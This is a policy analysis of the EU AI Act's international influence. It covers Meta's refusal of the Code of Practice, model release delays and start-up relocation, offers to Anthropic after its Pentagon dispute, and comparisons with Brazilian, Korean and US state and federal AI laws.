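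The Commission replied that companies could choose whether to sign the Code but still had to follow the law. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies that did not sign would "have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and might face closer scrutiny, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. A spokesperson also called the Code "a solid benchmark", as The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reported. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the Commission could not compel any developer to answer such requests until August 2026, so Meta faced few consequences for refusing at first.

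Meta refused to sign the Code, which shows that access to the EU market was not enough to make every large American developer accept it. Meta remained in that market and subject to the Act.

Meta's public safety framework is dated 14 July 2025, four days before the company refused to sign the Code. Since Meta had a framework without signing, the Code is probably not the main reason the signatories have them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Meta knew that the AI Act would soon require it to assess and reduce the same kinds of risk.

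## Do strict rules drive models and companies away? Release delays and relocation

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice but kept selling in the EU. A company that objects to European rules can go further by releasing a model late in Europe, withholding it, or moving its own offices abroad. Only the first two cut Europeans off from a product, at least for a time.

### How often developers held models back

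The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the most systematic count of delayed and withheld releases in June 2026. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

That is about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in Britain, roughly matching the 68 cases whose causes GovAI examined. GovAI attributes 56 of these mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three fall in neither group. If the split was similar in both markets, regulation held back about 9% of releases in the EU.

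The regulation involved was mostly data protection law, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied during the last ten months of the data, and from January to May 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain. But the Commission could not yet enforce those duties, and the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

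Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from the best model at the time. GovAI checked this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one ranking. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus without opening its chat website to EU users. Developers in the EU could still build on the model from the first day through Anthropic's programming interface. A privacy problem could explain the difference, because a chat website collects personal data directly from the public, but so could an ordinary delay in preparing a consumer product.

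Meta held back about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, more than the other companies. Its exposure to privacy law is a likelier explanation than low earnings in Europe, since Facebook and Instagram have huge audiences there. Meta wanted to train on its users' posts, and it had already received the GDPR's largest fines. It also let anyone download many of its models for free, so it lost little revenue by releasing them late in Europe.

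GovAI also found that delays became rarer over time. It suggests this happened because developers grew from research groups into commercial companies, with legal departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators gradually explained how privacy law applies to language models. If the commercial explanation is right, growing European demand makes delays less likely, so slow adoption would affect when models reach Europe even if no company left the market.

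### Britain and the EU under nearly the same privacy law

GovAI thinks the likely reasons for the difference between Britain's 7% and the EU's 11% are more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how to apply the GDPR to language models. The text of the law cannot explain much of the difference, because Britain still has most of the GDPR. Market size cannot explain it either, because Britain is the smaller market and had fewer delays.

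One example, described in *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025), is Meta's May 2024 plan to train its Llama models on Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. Instead of asking for consent, Meta let users opt out and relied on *legitimate interest*, a legal basis that allows a company to use personal data if its need outweighs the effect on people's rights. On 6 June the campaign group noyb complained to 11 national authorities. Eight days later, Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's authority.

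Meta also paused its plan in Britain, but announced on 13 September that it would go ahead after making it easier for users to object. The British regulator did not formally approve the plan and left Meta responsible for showing that it complied. Ireland's authority, which other national authorities had often overruled, asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion. The board, which coordinates the national authorities, replied on 17 December with a three-part test: the company needs a lawful interest, the data must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. National authorities would still have to apply the test case by case. Arnal counts up to 46 possible readings of the law, from the EU's national authorities, the German states and three neighbouring countries that also apply the GDPR.

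Arnal concludes that the way the EU applies the GDPR, rather than the GDPR itself, holds back innovation. The comparison is convincing evidence about speed but weaker evidence of which side decided better, because the British regulator was quick partly because it left the legal risk with Meta. In the EU that risk was considerable. The board warned that if a company trains a model on personal data unlawfully, its later use of the model may be unlawful too, so a developer had good reason to wait for an answer.

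*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, argues that companies might leave the British market if Britain imposed duties they do not already meet, and that they would be less likely to leave the EU because its market is larger. The release data cannot test this because Britain has not imposed such duties. The data do suggest that companies may delay releases even in a large market if they cannot tell what its rules require.

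### Why the causes remain uncertain

GovAI had to infer the causes of delays from public sources, and it calls its attributions tentative. Developers that want looser rules benefit from blaming regulation, and developers whose products are not ready may blame it rather than admit that. Both would inflate the share of delays attributed to regulation. Companies might also keep quiet about legal worries to avoid a regulator's attention, which would lower that share.

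Companies have also blamed different laws for similar delays. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that explanations for recent delays in Europe cited the AI Act for OpenAI, the GDPR for Meta, and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms, for Apple. None of the AI Act's duties applied until February 2025, so before then it could have delayed OpenAI only if the company was anticipating them. Places outside Europe were sometimes affected too. When Meta tested facial recognition to verify users' identity, it left out Texas and Illinois as well as the EU and Britain.

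The four companies in GovAI's study do not include Apple, and the study counts models rather than the products built on them. A count of product features might show more delays. The 11% figure also treats minor variants the same as flagship models, and short delays the same as permanent absences.

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) presents GovAI's result as evidence that EU rules are "stalling AI adoption", but GovAI measured when models became available, not how widely they were adopted. Late releases probably explain little of the adoption gap at work, since British workers faced fewer delays than Dutch and Swedish workers but used AI no more than they did.

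The clean record for early 2026 covers only publicly available models. Developers released some others, including OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does, since a US export order in June led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and its public model Fable.

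The cause of a delay matters more than its length for EU influence over safety norms. A developer that launches late because of privacy law has not rejected the AI Act's testing or security duties. Release data up to May 2026 therefore provide little evidence that safety rules drive frontier models out of Europe.

### How many start-ups move abroad

Companies can also leave Europe. According to often-quoted figures, about one in ten EU scale-ups (start-ups that have begun to grow fast) relocates abroad, and about 85% of those go to the United States. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) takes these figures from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, though news reports sometimes credit them to the bank, which is the EU's lending arm.

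The Commission's Joint Research Centre found a much lower relocation rate among start-ups in general. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 3.3% to 4.3% for start-ups with venture capital and 0.3% to 0.5% for comparable ones without it. The study covered almost 17,000 venture-backed companies, according to Science|Business' *In some cases, partial relocation is unavoidable and may bring benefits*.

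*Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*, an earlier study from CEFS, a research centre at the Technical University of Munich, found that 6% of 11,000 venture-backed start-ups in 17 European countries had moved abroad. Those companies accounted for 17% of the value that all the start-ups had created.

| Group | Share that relocated abroad | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups without venture capital | 0.3% to 0.5% | Domnick and colleagues |
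| Start-ups with venture capital | 3.3% to 4.3% | Domnick and colleagues |
| Start-ups with venture capital, 17 European countries | 6% | CEFS |
| EU scale-ups | About 10% | Draghi's report, as the European Investment Bank cites it |
| Start-ups worth over $1 billion, 2008 to 2021 | Nearly 30% | Draghi's report, as the European Investment Bank cites it |

The studies are consistent with each other, because those that look at more successful companies find that a larger share have moved. Moving may explain part of that success, since a company that moves to the United States can raise more money and so is more likely to reach a value of $1 billion. Michiel Scheffer, who heads the EU's main fund for innovative start-ups, told Science|Business that there are "a lot of urban legends" on the subject and that only a small fraction leave. He is right about the number of companies, but those that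 leave account for a larger share of the total value.

Companies that relocate also rarely leave their home country entirely. Domnick and colleagues found that 97% of the venture-backed companies that moved kept some operations there, and that the chief executive stayed in about a quarter of cases. Many do what founders call a *flip*. They set up a new parent company, typically in the US state of Delaware, and make the original European company its subsidiary. The engineers may keep working in the same European offices. In some of the EIB's cases, the American company was little more than a shell that made the business look American to investors and customers.

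Relocation rates vary widely between EU countries. Science|Business gives 14.9% for Romania, 8.8% for Bulgaria and 7.7% for Lithuania, but only 1.9% for Italy and Spain. The GDPR and the AI Act apply equally in all five, so they can't account for the differences. Small home markets, a shortage of local investors, and national tax and company law are more likely reasons.

### Founders' reasons for leaving

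The consultancy EY interviewed founders and executives for the EIB and the Commission. It approached 440 companies and used interviews with 71 of them. Of the 71 companies, 55 had moved to the United States, 13 to Britain and three elsewhere. All had moved only in part, keeping technical and research staff in the EU.

The companies that relocated were most often seeking customers and money. The United States offered one large market and corporate buyers more willing to try new technology. American investors offered larger sums, and many preferred companies governed by law they knew. The EIB calls this preference the most significant immediate trigger for moving. In 11 cases investors explicitly asked the company to relocate, and other founders moved because they expected investors to ask. CEFS similarly finds that foreign venture capital, particularly American, is a strong predictor of relocation.

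Financing figures make the investors' role plausible. EU scale-ups have raised half as much capital after ten years in business as similar companies in San Francisco, according to the European Investment Bank's *The scale-up gap*. More than four in five EU scale-up deals have a foreign lead or sole investor, compared with 14% in San Francisco.

Founders also often complained to EY about regulation. They said that the AI Act slowed experiments at a stage when speed matters most, and that the GDPR brought legal uncertainty, high costs and the threat of steep fines. Other complaints concerned monthly tax filings in Germany, compulsory notaries and rules that make it hard to dismiss staff, none of which come from EU technology law. Some founders were looking at the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where they expected low taxes and officials willing to help them test new products.

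The AI Act cannot have burdened many of these companies before they left. EY's original list covered companies that moved between 2010 and 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied, though a few founders may have anticipated the Act after the Commission proposed it in 2021. EY also chose its sample from companies with a link to relocation and did not compare them with similar companies that stayed. If the companies that stayed complained about the AI Act just as much, the complaint would not explain why the others moved.

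Two surveys by organisations with a commercial interest give different impressions. The Brussels Times' *Amazon study says third of Belgian startups want to leave Europe* reports the reasons start-ups gave Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company: more venture capital elsewhere (56%), easier international growth (50%), better access to global markets (46%) and lower costs (44%). Regulation is not among these four, but when asked what would make them stay, the start-ups called for clearer and more proportionate rules.

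DutchBasecamp, which helps start-ups expand, asked founders directly about regulation and released the results with the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group. According to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 24% of founders had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it, but that figure doesn't separate the two groups. The European Investment Bank (EIB) is not neutral either, since it finances start-ups and exists to address shortages of capital.

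Customers and regulation are also hard to separate as reasons. Founders describe the EU's single market as a patchwork of national rules and languages, and 58% of those in DutchBasecamp's survey had delayed entering another EU country. Their complaint about regulation is that there are too many different rules, not that the rules are too strict. A single EU law such as the AI Act could reduce that problem if national authorities applied it consistently.

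Relocation of this kind weakens the EU's regulatory leverage only slightly in the short run, because the companies still sell in Europe and most of their engineers still live there. The loss may grow over time as profits and decisions move to the American parent company. Vasco Pereira da Silva, a lobbyist for start-ups, told Science|Business that Europe is "losing control over where value is captured" (*Targeted tax incentives and labour reform*).

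### Offers to Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 some European politicians hoped to attract a frontier developer. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and a judge temporarily blocked it.

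London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, within days. His letter praised the company's approach to safety and promised a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. Officials at the national government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then drafted proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock market listing there, as City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reported, citing the Financial Times. The officials planned to present the proposals when Amodei visited in late May.

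The German approach was much less official. Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for the Social Democrats, the junior party in Germany's governing coalition, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and to von der Leyen. He asked them to offer Anthropic a base in Berlin, Munich or Paris, new European investors and a guaranteed partnership with the Commission and leading governments. DW's *AI* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic's concern for the individual "fits the legal situation in Europe". Mieves treated strict European law as an attraction, whereas the usual complaint is that it drives companies away. He admitted that the plan would probably fail and said he had proposed it to start a debate.

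Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told DW he doubted that Anthropic would relocate. Its main investors include Amazon and Google, and it depends on American cloud computing and capital markets, so a move could endanger its contracts and finances. Its commercial business was also booming despite its quarrel with the US government. Abbou thought a joint AI laboratory in Europe was more realistic.

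Anthropic expanded in London but did not move there. In April 2026 it took office space for 800 people, while its staff in the city numbered a little over 200. About 60 of those were AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told The National that the company's dispute with the Pentagon might have hastened the decision and made it a signal to Washington. But she said the expansion could well have happened within a few years anyway, because of Britain's tax rates and skilled workers (*Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, 2026). Anthropic announced the expansion weeks before British officials were due to present their proposals to Amodei.

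Anthropic's later moves make London look like part of a general expansion. According to TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*, Anthropic said in July that it would double its staff in New York, already its largest office outside San Francisco, to 1,000. In October it opened an office in Singapore (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). That month it was also reportedly setting up a consultancy for European companies with the investment firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*). Germany may therefore get a sales and advisory business instead of the headquarters Mieves had in mind.

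### Where frontier developers put their researchers

London has also attracted other developers. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of office space there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, according to Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London*. In 2014 Google bought the London start-up that grew into Google DeepMind, and it is now moving teams into a new 11-storey building at King's Cross. OpenAI has committed to making London its biggest research centre outside the United States. The Canadian developer Cohere is tripling its London office. Young (2026), in *Cohere triples its London base*, links that decision to demand from the British government and businesses.

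A property developer quoted by Constantin explained why these companies chose London: "It's all about talent." DeepMind's long presence has helped to create a pool of experienced researchers there, and new arrivals can recruit from it. The companies are unlikely to have chosen London to stay outside the EU's rules, because they all sell in the EU and a British address gives them no advantage under the AI Act.

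OpenAI's decisions in April 2026 suggest that companies have different reasons for where they place researchers and where they place data centres. It announced plans to more than double its British workforce within days of abandoning a large data centre in north-east England. The National attributes the cancellation to high energy costs and worries about future British copyright law. Wilkinson added that technology companies were probably weighing Britain against the EU, which has a larger market and uniform rules.

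Some developers choose the EU. Mistral, the main EU-based developer of large language models, has its headquarters in Paris. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, chose Paris for AMI Labs, the company he started after leaving Meta in late 2025 to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. Anthropic has hired sales, engineering and research staff in Dublin, and opened a small research office in Zurich, which is outside the EU. These few examples cannot show that EU rules have no deterrent effect, and the AI Act barely affects a new laboratory until it has a product on the market.

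### What changes when a company moves

Different legal and practical consequences depend on different facts about a company, and the address of its headquarters decides only some of them.

| Consequence | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | Where the company sells its models, and where people use its systems' output |
| On-site inspection by the AI Office | Whether the company has business premises in the EU |
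| Lead authority under the GDPR | Which EU country has the company's main EU office |
| Tax on profits | Where the company is resident for tax, and where it earns its profits |
| Export controls and similar orders | Mainly where the company is based and where its technology comes from |

A French start-up that reincorporates in Delaware but keeps its French customers has the same duties under the AI Act as before. It could escape them only by ceasing to serve Europe, which it could do without moving. Moving out of the EU does make inspection harder, because AI Office staff could enter an Anthropic office in Dublin but not one in London.

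Location within the EU matters more under the GDPR, because a company with no main office in the EU has no lead authority and may face several at once. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, Italy's authority blocked its app while the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations, as Arnal describes.

Tax can influence where a company puts an office, but it doesn't clearly favour Britain. Wilkinson cites Britain's lower corporation tax as an attraction, although Ireland's is even lower.

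Laboratories also give a local regulator more experts to recruit, although it has to compete with the laboratories' salaries. Constantin reports that the American companies' arrival in London has already made it harder for British start-ups to hire.

A government can get access to a developer's models without hosting its headquarters. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, when the company had only a few hundred staff in the country. Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and model evaluation when the company opened its office there. Both governments got access by cooperating with Anthropic rather than through a law like the AI Act.

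Where a company is headquartered matters most when a government wants to stop it from serving people in other countries. The EU can set conditions only on what a developer does in the European market or for people there. In June 2026, the American government could order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Read literally, the order included Anthropic's own British researchers in London.

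Moving the headquarters to Berlin would not have removed this exposure on its own. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on computing from Nscale, a London company, but that the computers are in West Virginia. American authorities could still reach them there. To get largely beyond their reach, a developer would also have to move its computing, its researchers and much of its financing. It would then come under European export controls instead, and European governments would gain a say over who outside Europe may use its models, which market access does not give them.

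## Do other lawmakers copy the AI Act?

A foreign law that resembles the AI Act is evidence of a de jure effect only if its drafters borrowed from the EU. Brazil's bill and Colorado's law have the clearest links to the Act, but the bill has stalled and Colorado has cut its law back. California and New York regulate frontier models much as the Code of Practice does, though most of what their laws share with the Code is older than the Code.

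### The laws side by side

The table compares the AI Act with six laws and bills elsewhere. Much of the information on South Korea and Brazil comes from CEPA, and Japan's entry comes from Prabhakar and colleagues. The entries on the American frontier laws draw mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

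| Law or bill | Status | Risk tiers | Duties on the most capable models | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | In force; high-risk rules postponed | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties only | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | "High-impact" systems; no banned uses | Risk management for models trained with very large amounts of computing | KRW 30 million (about EUR 21,000) |
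| Brazil: bill 2338/2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024; still in the lower house in November 2026 | Excessive, high and lower risk | Extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2% of Brazilian turnover, up to BRL 50 million per violation |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Passed in 2025 | None | Guidance only | None |
| Colorado: AI Act of 2024 | Passed, then limited | High-risk systems | None | $20,000 per violation |
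| California: SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to apply from January 2027 | None | Similar to California's | $3 million for repeat violations |

Chile's government also proposed a bill in May 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk and bans those in the top tier.

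Of the entries in the table, Brazil's bill is the most similar to the AI Act. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025), the legal scholar Marco Almada describes its framework as inspired by the Act, with stronger protection of fundamental rights. He cites an article co-written by Laura Schertel Mendes, rapporteur for the commission of jurists that drafted the text, so the evidence for a link goes beyond similarity. Other parts of the bill have local origins. The ceiling on fines matches the one in Brazil's 2018 data protection law. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill would also make AI developers pay rights holders. The AI Act only requires a copyright policy.

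None of this is binding yet. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of Brazil's lower house, postponed the vote until the house could reach a deal with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The text was still changing, and industry had already got some of the high-risk rules weakened.

Colorado's law, like the AI Act, puts duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. American lawyers described it as influenced by the EU, and one law firm headlined its summary "From Brussels to Boulder". Their view is weaker evidence than a statement from the drafters would be. Influence was possible, since Colorado passed its law three years after the Commission published its proposal, though a few weeks before the EU formally adopted the Act.

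South Korea's law resembles the AI Act mostly in vocabulary. CEPA finds that it borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but leaves out the heavy checks before launch. A developer of a high-impact system files a risk review with the science ministry and can choose to seek outside certification. Officials enforce the law mostly after the system is on sale. The AI Act's lower ceiling for fines, EUR 15 million, is about 700 times South Korea's maximum, so a large developer could treat the Korean penalty as a minor expense.

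Similar definitions are weak evidence that a law copied the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so another law with the same wording may have taken it from there. Covering conduct abroad is also weak evidence of copying. South Korea's law covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, much as the AI Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but this approach predates the AI Act. American courts have applied antitrust law to foreign conduct with effects at home since 1945.

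### SB 53 and the Code of Practice

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the most important case for safety norms because it binds the companies that build frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code. The table compares its main provisions with the Code and the parts of the AI Act that the Code is based on.

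| Subject | SB 53 | Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or designated individually |
| Safety framework | Publish it, review it yearly, publish major changes within 30 days | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy; publish a summary only where necessary |
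| Report on each new model | Publish it by the time of release | Send it to the AI Office by the time of release |
| Risks | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI with little human control, loss of control | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No fixed number |
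| Protection of model weights | Describe it in the framework | Meet a minimum defined by the attacker's skill and budget |
| Outside evaluation | State whether the company used any | Required, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators |
| Unacceptable risk | No duty to hold the model back | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
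| Whistleblowers | Notify staff of their rights and give them an anonymous channel | Examples of good practice in the Code; a separate EU directive protects staff |

The California and EU texts have the same basic structure. The main difference is that California requires developers to inform the public, while the EU requires them to satisfy a regulator, which sees far more information than the public does.

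California's SB 53 contains few of the things that the EU added to existing company practice, which suggests that California did not copy the EU. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, require outside evaluation or stop a developer from releasing a model it considers too dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already adopted the parts that match the Code best, such as frameworks with risk thresholds, before either text existed. Incident reporting may be an exception. California's 15-day limit equals the longest of the Code's four deadlines, and both texts shorten the deadline for more serious cases, but CSIS offers no evidence that one came from the other.

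In July 2025, the month the EU published the Code, California legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluation to SB 53, but they dropped it from the final version. Despite the timing, the EU was at most one of several possible sources for the requirement. New York's first draft of the RAISE Act contained a similar one, and California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, would have put duties on auditors.

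SB 1047 is the best evidence that California lawmakers had their own ideas. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. According to CSIS, EU legislators never considered either measure, and experts told the think tank that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, before the EU had published a draft of the Code.

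CSIS concludes that the American and European rules evolved together and that a Brussels effect is unlikely to explain their similarities. It traces much of the common ground to President Biden's 2023 executive order. American state bills took their computing threshold from that order, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark while writing the AI Act's chapter on models. Some of the same people worked on both sets of rules. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the Code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the Code's transparency chapter and the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The same few developers lobbied on both the American and European rules, and in July 2025 Anthropic published a template transparency law for legislators.

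CSIS has a reason to play down the EU's part, since it wants a hostile administration in Washington to accept the state laws and tells it not to see them as imported European rules. But one of the paper's two authors, Laura Caroli, is an adviser in the European Parliament, and the dates support the argument. Experts involved in both places could also carry European ideas to Sacramento, and this overlap makes it very hard to say which government influenced which.

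New York's RAISE Act follows California's SB 53 more closely than it follows the EU AI Act. Early versions required third-party audits, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying high-risk models. The final text dropped all three provisions and adopted SB 53's thresholds. The one remaining difference is a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits. CSIS calls this pattern a "lock-in effect", in which SB 53 became the benchmark once industry had accepted it.

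The theory of the Brussels effect predicts that companies already bound by EU rules will lobby for the same rules at home. The disappearance of the audit requirements also counts against that prediction. Most leading American developers had promised in the Code to use outside evaluators, but CSIS says industry opposition made such requirements fragile in California and New York. It does not say which companies objected.

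The laws may cover more developers than CSIS suggests. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above California's threshold, made by xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between the European and Californian thresholds. But developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use. None of the three models is Anthropic's, yet the company evidently considers itself covered, since it published a framework to comply with California's SB 53.

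### Federal bills to override the states

Any European influence that arrives through US state laws will last only as long as those laws do. The Trump administration wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" in its legislative framework of March 2026, according to Biometric Update. Trump's order of December 2025 had already created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and proposed withholding some federal money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Congress has been more reluctant. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules.

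The bipartisan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, was much narrower. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate" the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people sell and use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have moved the substance of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal law. It kept California's computing threshold and incident deadlines, and added audits by licensed independent organisations every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day.

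Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says coverage depends on how much a developer invests in AI research, whereas coverage under the EU's rules depends on the model. Nat Purser of the policy group AVERI welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" of state law in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

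Senators were drafting a stronger bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court, and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Congress has passed none of these bills.

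An override's effect on European influence would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress cancelled them without replacing them, American developers would lose a domestic duty that overlaps with the Code, and the EU's rules would become the main binding ones they face. The House drafts would instead apply a version of SB 53 nationwide, including whatever small part of it came from Europe. Compulsory audits would bring American law closer to the Code, but the idea has American roots in Illinois's bill and Virginia's work on licensing independent verifiers.

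The June draft would have placed fewer limits on the state laws most like Europe's. States could still have regulated how companies use AI, as Colorado does for decisions such as hiring. Colorado's duties on developers might not have survived, because developing a system is hard to separate from deploying it. A federal law would also give other governments a second model to copy, written by the country where most frontier developers are based.

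### Why few governments copy the Act

CEPA's study found that only two governments, Brazil's and Canada's, were drafting laws similar to the AI Act. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. CEPA also counts two Peruvian laws that resemble the Act, but reports that analysts doubt Peru can enforce them. Norway is adopting the Act itself through its treaty links with the EU, so it falls outside the Brussels effect as defined here. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland have chosen lighter or narrower rules.

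One explanation is the Act's complexity. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo points out that it combines product-safety audits, tests for effects on fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single statute, which he calls a "patchwork effect". EU lawyers find the Act hard to interpret, and a foreign ministry looking for a ready-made text will find it harder still. Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal experts to run such a system. These are good reasons not to copy the whole Act, but a government could still copy just the chapter on frontier models, which is fairly short.

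The EU also legislated before international bodies had finished their own work, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. Governments that wanted a common standard could wait for those texts instead of copying the AI Act, and Switzerland chose the treaty. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules, which gives governments another reason to wait.

Governments also see more to gain from AI than they saw in collecting personal data, and the Act makes companies pay for documentation and checks before they earn anything. South Korea paired its law with tax breaks and research funds for domestic developers. Almada expects some legislators to avoid the EU's approach to assert control over their own technology or to side with other allies.

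None of these explanations concerns how much AI Europeans use. Slow adoption could still matter indirectly if foreign governments believed that strict rules had caused it. Neither CEPA nor Almada gives an example of a government that rejected the Act for that reason.

The usual reply is that it is too early to judge, because privacy laws took decades to spread and the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. CEPA accepts that an AI disaster could make politicians turn to an existing text. There was a partial test in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in the United States about AI-driven cyberattacks. Members of Congress became more interested in binding rules, but they turned to California's text rather than the AI Act.

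### The risk of exporting weaker protection of rights

Almada and Anca Radu raised a different objection in 2024. They expected parts of the Act to spread, and thought this could leave people's rights less protected than the EU intends.

Their argument starts from the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have authorised it to, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis on its own. It therefore passed the AI Act mainly under its power to create a single market, and modelled the rules for high-risk systems on product-safety law. Product-safety law usually measures risk by multiplying a harm's likelihood by its severity. That works for a lift that might fall, but works badly for harms to dignity or equality that nobody can express as a number, or for practices that do little damage each time but a lot in total. For example, if several employers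 use the same biased hiring tool, each rejection may look minor, but together they can shut some applicants out of a whole trade.

The Act also leaves much of its interpretation to private bodies. Developers usually check their own systems and must turn broad legal principles into software requirements. Standards organisations work out the details in technical discussions that the public rarely joins.

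Almada and Radu described two ways these weaknesses could spread abroad. Companies and customers in other countries may assume that a system that meets the EU's famously strict rules must respect people's rights, and stop looking for other problems. Governments short of technical staff may also copy the Act with its gaps, although most of them, unlike the EU, could legislate on rights directly. Almada and Radu considered this second route less likely. They also worried about the Council of Europe's treaty, which might have filled the gaps, because the Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted it to be compatible with the AI Act.

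Brazil is the best counterexample, because its legislators took the Act's structure and set out to add stronger rights. They could do so because they did not face the EU's legal limits, as Almada himself noted a year later. By then he had also come to expect the Act to have less influence than the GDPR, which would limit how far its flaws spread to other countries' laws.

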